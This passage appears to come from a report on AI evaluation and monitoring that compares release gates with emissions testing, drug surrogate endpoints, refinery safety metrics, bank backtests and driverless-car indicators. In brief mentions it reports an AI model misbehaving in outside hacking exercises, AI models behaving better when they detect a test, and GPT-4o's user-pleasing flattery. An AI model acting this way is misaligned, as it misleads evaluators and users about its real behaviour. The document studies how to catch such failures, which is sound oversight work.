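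- People: Other people may question assumptions that the first team shared. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect result on OpenAI's hacking exercises, but the UK AI Security Institute found serious misbehaviour with exercises of its own. Outsiders may miss other failures because they have less access to the model and its logs.
- Incentives: A monitoring team whose pay does not depend on the launch has less reason to choose a lenient threshold or dismiss an awkward result. This removes bias in how people use a metric, but not errors in the metric itself. A team that earns rewards for finding failures may exaggerate them.

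The best choice of monitor depends on why the gate is likely to miss failures. An honest second team that runs the same grader on the same test items may still miss every failure the first team missed. The Deployment Simulation study changed the input data but kept the grader, so it could reveal differences between testing and use but not failures the grader can't detect.

A developer can check how much a monitor adds by collecting confirmed failures that passed the gate and counting how many the monitor flags. These failures must come from a source other than the monitor, or the monitor will appear to catch them all. The result is uncertain with few cases. If the monitor flags 9 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The developer also needs to repeat the check after training, which can make even a held-out monitor less accurate.

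### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Even a perfect monitor cannot detect a failure that does not occur in the conversations it examines. If a failure occurs at rate r, the chance that n random conversations contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean conversations. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

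An automated grader is faster, but its errors add work. If it catches only 45% of the failures that passed the gate, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 670,000 conversations with no real failure detected. If it also flags 0.1% of good replies, reviewers will have about 670 false alarms to check.

A developer can avoid these numbers by multiplying the miss rates of two checks only if the checks miss independently, which is very hard to confirm when joint misses are rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* made this argument about separately written programs, concluding that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

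A sample with no failures can also hide a problem in a small group. If 1% of conversations concern medication, a random sample of 300,000 contains about 3,000 of them. Finding no failures in those 3,000 rules out only a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 for medication conversations. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about medical AI that predicts diagnoses or risks. Average accuracy can hide a decline for some patients, and the correct diagnosis needed to check a prediction may arrive late or not at all. The paper recommends testing for changes in the data and in accuracy, then finding the affected patients and collecting more correct answers to check their predictions against.

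Such targeted sampling finds more failures for the same effort, but only where someone has thought to look. Its results also need to be weighted by the sampled group's share of all conversations. If reviewers find 20 failures in 10,000 medication conversations, the failure rate in that group is 0.2%. Since the group makes up 1% of all conversations, it adds 2 failures per 100,000 conversations to the overall rate. The sample does not show how many failures occur in other conversations.

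User reports can come from any conversation, so they can reveal failures that nobody expected or that are too rare for a random sample to catch. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would take a sample of about 30 million conversations without that failure. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would occur about ten times daily, and a single detailed report could be enough to start an investigation.

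Reports are a poor guide to how common a failure is. People report only what they notice and care about, so an absence of complaints is weak evidence that a model is safe. Users may enjoy flattery or believe an invented fact, and someone harmed by another person's use of a chatbot may not know that AI was involved. News coverage can also increase the number of reports without any change in the model.

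Incident reports from staff, customers or outside investigators usually contain more detail, which helps engineers find the cause and search for similar cases. They over-represent severe and visible harms, and companies may be slow to disclose embarrassing incidents. If a developer receives accurate reports of ten incidents, it knows that at least ten occurred, but it cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many went unreported.

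## What did car emissions testing and drug approval learn from gaps between test and use?

Regulators of cars and medicines both learned to check approved products against a second measure. Some cars that passed the approval test polluted far more on the road, and some drugs that improved a sign of disease, as doctors had hoped, made patients more likely to die. Volkswagen cheated on the car test, and much of the industry also designed cars to do well on it, but the drug failures involved no cheating.

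### The European laboratory cycle

Before selling a new model in the European Union, a carmaker must get it through official tests, a process called type approval. For decades the main test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, covering 11 km at an average of 34 km/h. This made results comparable between cars, but manufacturers also knew exactly which conditions to design for.

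The test measured both carbon dioxide (CO2), which depends on how much fuel a car burns, and pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. Carmakers have a strong incentive to lower the official CO2 figure. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer whose new cars exceed its average target pays €95 per car for every gram per kilometre (g/km) over the target, so a company that sells a million cars would pay €95 million for exceeding it by 1 g/km.

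Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit group, have for years compared cars' official CO2 emissions with their emissions on the road. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, put road emissions 4% above the official figure for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% above it for those registered in 2016. ICCT (2024) found that official emissions from combustion and hybrid cars fell by 28 g/km between 2009 and 2022, but emissions on the road fell by only 10 g/km, about a third as much. Manufacturers could lower their official figures without illegal software because the rules let them choose favourable test conditions, such as starting with a fully charged battery.

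From 2017 the EU replaced the NEDC with a longer and faster laboratory cycle, the WLTP. This roughly halved the gap, according to the *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024). The gap then grew again, from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to 14% for those registered in 2022, according to fuel records that drivers entered on a German website. Changes in driving habits or in the mix of cars could explain some of this growth, but it is also consistent with manufacturers learning to do well on the new test.

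### How an on-road test exposed Volkswagen

The study that exposed the Volkswagen NOx scandal was meant to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, not to find fraud, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers. In late 2012 the ICCT asked for proposals to test diesel cars sold in the United States, where NOx limits were stricter than in Europe. West Virginia University won the contract, worth about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

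Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested three diesel cars in a laboratory and on roads chosen for their varied conditions. On the road, they used a portable emissions measurement system, which is carried in the car and analyses its exhaust during the drive. The two Volkswagens met the US limit in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of NOx and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both tests measured the same pollutant, so a change of metric could not explain the difference.

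Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but California's regulator retested the cars and still found high emissions. On September 3, 2015, nearly 16 months after the university's report, Volkswagen engineers admitted to using a "defeat device", software that recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and switched on the full exhaust treatment only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. A regulator could have repeated the laboratory test every year without finding the problem.

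On-road measurements also helped to check whether the recall repairs worked. In Bishop's *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group*, NOx emissions were 83% lower than before the repairs, and 91% lower among cars that had received the full repair.

### When the road test became part of approval

The problem went beyond one company. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering more than 6,400 km, and found average NOx emissions of about seven times the European limit. Before the scandal, a European working group was already preparing to add a road test to type approval.

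New models have had to pass this test, called Real Driving Emissions, since September 2017. A car with portable equipment drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, through towns, countryside and motorways. The rules express the permitted result as a conformity factor:

conformity factor = emissions on the road / laboratory limit.

The laboratory limit for a diesel car was 80 mg of NOx per kilometre. For road tests, the EU multiplied this limit by a "conformity factor", initially 2.1, so a car could emit 168 mg/km and still pass. It lowered the factor to 1.43 in 2020 and to 1.1, or 88 mg/km, for new models in 2023. The allowance was meant to account for the imprecision of portable instruments and to give manufacturers time to adapt. Regulators measured the same pollutant in the same unit but needed a different threshold for the road. AI developers also need a different threshold when they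 move a metric from hard test prompts to ordinary conversations.

Varied routes and traffic make the road test harder for software to recognise. However, once the test became part of approval, manufacturers had a reason to optimise for it, and its limits on temperature, altitude and driving style exclude some real conditions. The EU has therefore kept separate checks on cars already in use. For CO2, authorities compare selected cars' emissions with their official figures and look for strategies that artificially improve test results.

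### What the on-board meters found

Since 2021, new combustion and hybrid cars in the EU have also carried a meter that records the fuel they burn and the distance they travel over their lifetime. Manufacturers read the meters remotely or during servicing, and since 2023 national authorities have read them at routine inspections. The European Environment Agency (EEA) then matches each car's readings to its official test result, as its *Real-world emissions from cars and vans* explains. The EEA's latest dataset covers 9.9 million vehicles.

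Díaz and colleagues calculated the gap from these data for cars registered in each of three years:

| Year of registration | Combustion and ordinary hybrid cars | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 g/km on the road, compared with 24 g/km in the test, a gap of about 500%. These figures come from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, in which the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) used the official data.

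These figures depend on which cars report. The Commission's first calculation for 2021 put the gap at 21.2% for petrol and diesel cars, but it covered only 7.2% of that year's new cars, and a few manufacturers with many heavy models supplied most of the data. Díaz and colleagues had many more cars for 2021, though their 2023 result for ordinary cars still covers only about 13% of registrations. They also compared the meter data with drivers' own records on the German website, which showed a smaller gap of 11% to 12% but also a slight rise.

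The gap for plug-in hybrids is so large because their official figure depends on an assumption about drivers. These cars have a battery that owners can charge from the mains, as well as an engine. The test measures emissions with a charged and a depleted battery, then combines them using a "utility factor", the share of distance that the car is expected to cover on electricity:

official emissions = u × emissions with a charged battery + (1 − u) × emissions with a depleted battery.

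Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits nothing on electricity and 150 g/km with its engine. If its official utility factor assumes that 80% of its distance is electric, its official figure is 30 g/km. If owners rarely charge it and cover only 30% of the distance on electricity, it emits 105 g/km, or 3.5 times as much. This error would occur even if the laboratory measured the engine perfectly. In *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), Commission researchers estimated average emissions of 131 g/km for petrol plug-ins and 166 g/km for ordinary petrol cars. Plug-ins do emit less on average, but the official figures greatly exaggerate the difference.

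The EU planned to correct the utility factor in two steps. After the first, in 2025, manufacturers lengthened the electric range of many models, which offset three-quarters of the rise the correction caused in those models' official emissions, according to T&E's *Still smoking*. T&E takes this as proof that corrections lead to better cars. But it also attributes much of the growing gap between official and real-world emissions to heavier, more powerful, longer-range models, so a longer electric range does not guarantee that real-world emissions will fall as much as official ones.

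On November 28, 2026, the day before the second step was due, the Commission proposed to postpone it until 2030 for plug-ins with an electric range of at least 80 km. It argued that the delay would give manufacturers a chance to invest in better models, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Germany's car industry association welcomed the proposal, but the European Parliament and member states can still object to it. The meters had worked, but nothing obliged the Commission to act on inconvenient readings.

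The readings may eventually count towards approval targets. By the end of 2026, the Commission has to publish a method for using real-world data to adjust manufacturers' average emissions from 2030. If the readings counted, carmakers would have a reason to optimise for the meters. This seems less dangerous than optimising for a laboratory cycle, since the main honest way to lower a lifetime fuel reading is to make cars that burn less fuel. But tampering and selective reporting would become more tempting, and manufacturers collect much of the data.

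### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats and raised deaths

Drug regulators face a similar choice of what to measure. Patients want to live longer or feel better, but a trial that waits for deaths can take years. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for the outcome. Many drugs that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes, but some other surrogates have failed badly.

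People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers, and survivors with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the beats would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both drugs for certain rhythm disorders, but doctors also gave them to heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms.

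The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987 with US government funding, tested this reasoning. Doctors first gave each patient drugs to see whether one would suppress the extra beats. One did in about three-quarters of the 2,309 patients. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were equally likely to continue with the successful drug or switch to a placebo. So every patient who took a drug in the main trial had already shown the desired result on the surrogate.

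The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989 because too many patients on the drugs were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until 1991, when it was stopped too. During the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

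The extra heartbeats were a sign of heart damage, but suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs themselves could trigger fatal rhythms. This is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law, because the treatment changed the measure without producing the benefit the measure was meant to indicate.

Ordinary reports from doctors would probably not have revealed the harm. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. One more death among people with damaged hearts would not look suspicious. The trial revealed the harm because it counted deaths and compared them with deaths in a similar group that did not take the drugs.

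### Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials

Regulators kept using surrogates after CAST. Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions that have few good treatments. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) explains that a company needs to show a change in a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Patients get promising drugs sooner but take on more of the risk that the drugs do not help.

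Liu and colleagues followed 46 accelerated approvals for more than five years. Each approval was granted between 2013 and 2017 for a particular use of a cancer drug. Confirmatory trials showed a clinical benefit for 43% of the approvals, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024). Liu and colleagues found no improvement in survival or quality of life for another 41%, and results for the remaining 15% were not yet available. A drug in the 41% may still have helped some patients. Survival differences can also be hard to detect when patients in the comparison group later take the same drug.

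The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval. Only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit, so at least nine were converted without having shown one. In a larger set of 48 conversions, 29 relied on surrogate measures, so the second check was often the same kind as the first. A better result on another surrogate can add useful evidence, but it has the same weakness that CAST exposed.

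Confirmation is also slow. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the FDA or the companies had withdrawn 22% of the approvals, and that trials for another 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years. Over the study period, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, but the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The reform also lets the agency withdraw unproven drugs more quickly, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press (summarised in Medical Xpress, 2024).

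### Surveillance of medical AI

Regulators also watch medicines after approval through reports of side effects, health records and follow-up studies. Medical AI products need similar attention because they can become less accurate as hospitals, patients and equipment change. The sepsis model, for example, performed worse outside its developer's own tests. Yet a review that Dolin and colleagues cite found a plan for surveillance after deployment for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Some hospitals and companies may monitor their tools without having described this to the regulator, but 9% is still low given that the FDA stresses continued evaluation in its guidance.

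Dolin and colleagues describe three changes that can make a predictive model less accurate. The patients may change, for instance if a hospital begins to serve an older population. The disease may become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. Or the same symptoms may come to imply a different diagnosis, perhaps because a new disease has appeared. A shared metric suits this kind of drift. Dolin and colleagues propose choosing a performance measure M and the largest acceptable fall, τ, and then testing whether

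M before deployment − M after deployment > τ.

Setting τ in advance makes it harder to explain away a decline, but the test cannot detect whether M was a poor surrogate for patients' health from the start.

Chatbots are harder to monitor because they have no fixed task. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google staff, recommends using fixed questions, AI graders and expert review to assess accuracy, safety and usefulness at every stage, from the base model to deployment. The paper says complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring, partly because people change how they use a model as they gain experience. Its long-term aim is for monitoring to include users' health outcomes, although hospitals and developers often cannot combine their data. Tracking outcomes would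 be closer to what the CAST drug trial did than more grading would be.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Volkswagen's software fully controlled emissions only when it detected a test, and some AI models also behave better when they detect one. Repeating the approval test does little to reveal this, so testers need conditions that the system cannot distinguish from real use. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their software to detect tests, whereas a model can learn to do so without anyone intending it. Investigating what people knew may therefore expose a fraud, but it will not necessarily expose this behaviour in a model. Realistic conditions are also easier to arrange for a car, which can be driven on a public road, than for an untested AI agent.

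The drug surrogates are a closer match for GPT-4o's flattery. Users' ratings were a plausible stand-in for good answers, just as fewer extra heartbeats seemed to be for a healthier heart. OpenAI's A/B test had a comparison group, as CAST did, but more importantly, it compared the groups largely on approval and usage, while CAST compared deaths.

AI developers rarely have an outcome as clear as death or grams of CO2. No instrument directly measures a chatbot's honesty, for example, so a held-out monitor is usually another imperfect measure. If it disagrees with the release gate, the disagreement alone does not show which is right.

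Outsiders also have less access to AI in use than to cars on the road. A university team needed about $69,000 and three cars to measure what Volkswagen's approval tests had missed. Researchers can send test questions to a public chatbot, but they cannot see other people's conversations. The developer decides how much to publish about those, whereas European law requires carmakers to fit meters to their cars and hand over the readings.

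The greatest practical difference is speed. A drug's active ingredient stays the same, so doctors can still use the results of a six-year trial to decide whether to prescribe it. Developers update a chatbot several times a year, so a six-year study of any one version would come too late. But developers can also collect evidence faster, because a popular chatbot produces millions of conversations a day. They can fix problems faster too. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, while owners of Volkswagen cars had to wait for a recall. AI companies could quickly compare versions on outcomes that matter to users, though harms that build up over months, such as dependence on a chatbot, would still take months to measure.

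## How do refineries, banks and driverless car operators combine approval and operating metrics?

Banks use the same test to get a model of trading losses approved and to check it in use, which works because the real results arrive every day. Refineries need separate measures for major accidents and everyday injuries, since one can get worse while the other improves. Driverless car operators face a similar problem, because a fleet with a low crash rate can still have specific faults.

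### A refinery with its best ever injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a stack that was open to the air and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Eight months before the explosion, the refinery had reported its "best ever" injury rate to a senior BP executive, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

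That rate measured personal safety, meaning accidents such as falls that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions from the plant itself. The two need different precautions, since a handrail that prevents falls won't stop a tower from overflowing.

Process safety at Texas City was getting worse. Leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By August 2004 the site accounted for over 90% of the year's losses from process accidents across BP's refineries. BP tracked the leaks but did not use them to manage the refinery. Its executives considered intervening further, but held back because injury rates had improved.

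On March 15, 2005, a safety plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever. The explosion happened six days after that.

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP, like other companies, had relied mainly on injury rates to measure process safety at its five US refineries, which gave it false confidence. BP also combined the refineries' figures before they reached senior managers, who could therefore miss a bad result at one site.

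The main problem was the choice of measure, since even a perfectly accurate count of falls would have been little help in judging the risk of an explosion. Underreporting may also have been a problem. According to the site's own plan, staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences.

Removing the reward from a measure reduces the temptation to manipulate it but can also lead people to neglect the work behind it. BP tracked how many process safety tasks the refinery finished on time, but in 2003 it removed this figure from its bonus formula. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the site's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in bonuses. Budget cuts and staff turnover may also have contributed. To avoid such neglect, an AI developer could keep a monitor out of model training but still hold managers responsible for acting on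 its results.

Texas City also had something like a release gate. BP's rules required a safety review before restarting a unit, which would have cleared non-essential workers from the area, but staff did not carry it out. According to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, all those who died were in or near contractors' trailers close to the unit. The review might therefore have saved many of them.

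### Four tiers of process safety measures

CSB recommended that the industry develop common indicators for process safety. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, published them as Recommended Practice 754. API (2024) describes four tiers:

| Tier | What companies count | Examples | Who defines the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | A release that kills someone, forces a community to evacuate or causes over $100,000 of fire damage | The standard |
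| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A release that causes a recordable injury or over $2,500 of fire damage | The standard |
| 3 | Events that put safeguards to the test but stopped short of Tiers 1 and 2 | Going beyond a safe operating limit, or triggering a safety system | Each company |
| 4 | Whether staff carry out safety work | Inspections, training and reviews before a restart | Each company |

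The standard counts an injury only if an unplanned release caused it, so a campaign against slips, trips and falls cannot improve the score. It also counts any release in which enough material escapes, even if nobody is hurt.

API collects data on Tier 1 and Tier 2 events from companies each year. It calculates a rate by multiplying the number of events by 200,000 and dividing by hours worked. A refinery with three events in 2 million hours would have a rate of 0.3, or roughly 0.3 events a year per 100 full-time workers. Common definitions make it possible to compare companies and track the industry over time.

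However, serious releases are rare at any one refinery, so a year without one is weak evidence of safety. Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures provide more data and earlier warnings, but companies define them differently, so API does not collect them. Tier 4 measures are also the easiest to record as met when they have not been. At Texas City, staff had ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure without completing them.

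A developer of AI agents could make similar distinctions. An agent that publishes private data would cause a Tier 1 or Tier 2 event, while one that tries to but is stopped by a security check would cause a Tier 3 event. A developer who counted only successful breaches would miss a rise in attempts.

### Nuclear plants report, and inspectors check

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses each nuclear plant using performance indicators supplied by the operator and findings from its own inspectors. NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics* describes how the inspectors independently verify the indicators. They also examine areas that the indicators measure only partly or not at all.

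Inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found extensive corrosion on the lid of its reactor vessel, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that NRC should have identified or prevented the damage but had not obtained accurate information about the plant's condition.

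On March 25, 2026, NRC voted for a leaner oversight system which, together with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The two inspectors based at each plant will stay. In the vote record, NRC cites signs of improvement since 2000, including fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns, poor indicators and serious inspection findings.

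The fall in unplanned shutdowns is good evidence that plants have become safer, since a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is looking. Inspection findings are harder to interpret because they depend on how much inspectors look. This was less of a problem until recently because inspection hours stayed roughly constant, but the NRC is now cutting those hours and changing its rules so that inspectors document fewer minor findings. A fall in findings in 2027 would not, on its own, show that plants have become safer.

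### How banks check their loss estimates

Banking offers the clearest example of a successful shared metric. Banks that trade in financial markets must hold capital, money of their own that can absorb losses. Some use an internal model to calculate how much they need. Under international standards set by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, these banks must "backtest" their models by comparing predictions with actual results.

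Each day, a bank's risk model estimates the 99% value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, that day is an exception. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a one-year backtesting report before a supervisor approves the model. The bank then continues the same test for as long as it uses the model.

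Supervisors count exceptions over 250 trading days. An accurate model should have 2.5 on average, but the number varies by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly x exceptions is

C(250, x) × 0.01ˣ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ˣ,

where C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities from which these figures follow:

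| Share of days on which losses really stay within the estimate | Chance of green | Chance of amber | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model whose estimates fail twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of a green result. A stricter limit would catch more bad models but also reject more good ones. The Basel Committee decided that no single threshold could keep both error rates low, so it created the amber zone, in which a supervisor can ask for more information.

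Supervisors multiply the bank's modelled capital requirement by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 after five exceptions and by 2.00 in the red zone, where they can also ban the model. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, the bank would have to raise its estimates by about 13% to cover 99%. The increase from 1.50 to 1.70 is also about 13%, so it roughly corrects the apparent error.

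The backtest remains informative even though banks know how it works. Markets determine most of the result, and the bank learns it within a day. A bank could avoid exceptions by overstating its likely losses, but it uses the same model to calculate its capital, so it would generally have to hold more capital. It cannot hide a bad day by losing the data, because a day with a missing result or estimate counts as an exception. The rules also exclude fees and commissions, since steady fee income could mask trading losses.

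Banks must count exceptions in two ways, and the higher total decides the zone. One count uses actual profits and losses, including those from trades made during the day. The other uses the profit or loss the bank would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions. The second count tests the model more directly because the model's estimate is based on those positions.

The backtest counts every loss above the estimate as one exception, even a loss ten times the estimate. It also reveals little about a crisis if the past year was calm. The Basel Committee therefore requires another test, which compares each trading desk's daily profits and losses as implied by the risk model with those from the bank's main pricing systems. If the two sets of figures have a rank correlation below 0.7, the desk cannot use the model. The test can expose a risk missing from the model before that risk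 causes a large loss.

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation resembles a bank's backtest, except that a bank's losses appear in its accounts, while a grader has to judge whether a chatbot has lied.

### Should banks see how the stress test works?

A backtest cannot show whether a bank would survive a severe recession, because most years do not contain one. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, therefore runs stress tests, which estimate large banks' losses in a hypothetical recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. Because the recession is hypothetical, nobody can compare the estimated losses with real ones the next day.

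For years the Federal Reserve kept parts of its stress test models secret to prevent banks from gaming the test. If a bank knew that a model underestimated the losses on one kind of loan, it could switch to those loans and do better on the test while taking more risk. Secrecy makes this harder, but also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the models and for banks to plan how much capital they will need.

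Large banks had long wanted more disclosure, and in December 2024 industry groups sued for more transparency and a say in the rules. In October 2025, a Federal Reserve staff memo described plans to publish the equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations of each stress-test model (Federal Reserve, 2025). *Fed’s Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as ‘Step in the Right Direction’* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected the changes to improve market discipline, fairness and effectiveness (Hintze, 2026).

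The Federal Reserve's board approved the stress test reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Each year, it will invite public comment on the hypothetical scenarios and any major changes to the models. From 2028, it will also average each bank's two most recent results.

*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report by 鲍, describes a disagreement over reforms to the Federal Reserve's bank stress test. Banking associations argued that public participation makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan. Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, went further and proposed, in effect, using the test as a monitor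 instead of a gate. He argued that the Federal Reserve should stop using an increasingly hollow exercise to set capital requirements, and should use stress tests more flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to roughly halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone could have this effect. If Rₜ is a bank's result in year t, the change in the two-year average is

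(Rₜ + Rₜ₋₁)/2 − (Rₜ₋₁ + Rₜ₋₂)/2 = (Rₜ − Rₜ₋₂)/2.

If the results vary independently around a stable level, this change is typically half as large as the change in a single year's result. But a real deterioration also shows up at only half its size in the first year. Any developer who averages a monitor's readings to reduce noise faces the same trade-off.

Publishing a stress-test model exposes it to public criticism, which can make it more accurate for the loans banks hold now, but also makes it easier for banks to choose loans whose losses it underestimates. The reforms are too recent to show which effect will be larger. All the large banks passed the 2026 test and then returned record sums to shareholders, but a perfect pass rate could mean either that the banks were strong or that the test was easy. The Federal Reserve could look for gaming by running a second, unpublished model on the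 same banks. If estimated losses fell on the published model but not on the unpublished one, banks would probably be adapting to the test.

### Why a crash rate is not enough for driverless cars

Before release, the developer of a driverless car can write a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough for its intended use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, uses safety performance indicators, each of which measures whether one of the claims in the safety case holds in use.

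Suppose a developer claims that its cars will wrongly pass a stopped school bus no more than once in 100,000 encounters. If they do so ten times in 100,000 encounters on the road, the claim is almost certainly false, even if no child has been hurt. The developer then knows which part of its safety case to revise. After release, the developer keeps the same claim and threshold but may measure performance differently, for instance with recordings of real buses instead of simulated ones.

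A crash rate could miss this fault completely. If a fleet had 80 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 400, its crash rate would be one fifth of theirs. That rate would stay the same if its cars also passed 50 stopped school buses without hitting anyone. As at Texas City, a good overall record would be accurate but would not measure the danger in question.

It also matters who counts the failures. If a car's software does not recognise a school bus and the car passes it illegally, the car may record nothing unusual. A camera on the bus would still record the violation because it does not depend on the car's software.

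Crash rates are still necessary, since all these measures are meant to prevent harm. But *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are hard to calculate from public data. California long required companies testing driverless cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving. A company could have fewer disengagements because its software was better or because it tested on easier roads. The state has since expanded its safety reporting, which also makes it harder to compare results over time.

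The US road safety regulator collects crash reports, but some are incomplete or unverified, and several can describe the same crash. The reports also lack the mileage needed to turn counts into rates. If one company has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in 1 million, the first has four times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate.

Even a crash rate per mile can mislead if the cars drive in different conditions. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has mileage records detailed enough for a better comparison. Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared Waymo's crash rate over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. This comparison is much more informative than a count of crashes, but it depends on matching the locations, types of road and driving conditions. Because Waymo has an interest in the result, Lin and colleagues want operators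 to explain their methods and outsiders to repeat the analysis where possible.

Evidence about the worst outcomes accumulates slowly, even when the record is good. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that they had a lower rate. Indicators of specific failures can provide evidence much sooner, but only about dangers the developer has thought to include.

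### When the same metric was enough

Conditions were unusually favourable for using the Basel backtest both to approve models and to monitor them. Supervisors wanted to know whether a model's estimates were right, and the results appeared daily in a form the bank could not easily manipulate. Even so, the Basel Committee added a separate test for risks that had not yet caused a loss.

A separate measure was most needed where the usual metric covered a different danger, as injury rates did at Texas City, or where serious harm was too rare to count. Stress tests are harder to check because the scenario they model has not happened. A second model can reveal disagreement, but there is no actual outcome to compare with either result. In AI, a developer can check a false claim about a web search against a log, much as a backtest compares a bank's forecasts with its actual results. A model's honesty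 in a crisis that has never happened can't be checked this way, which makes it more like a stress test.

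## How can a developer run shared and held-out metrics together?

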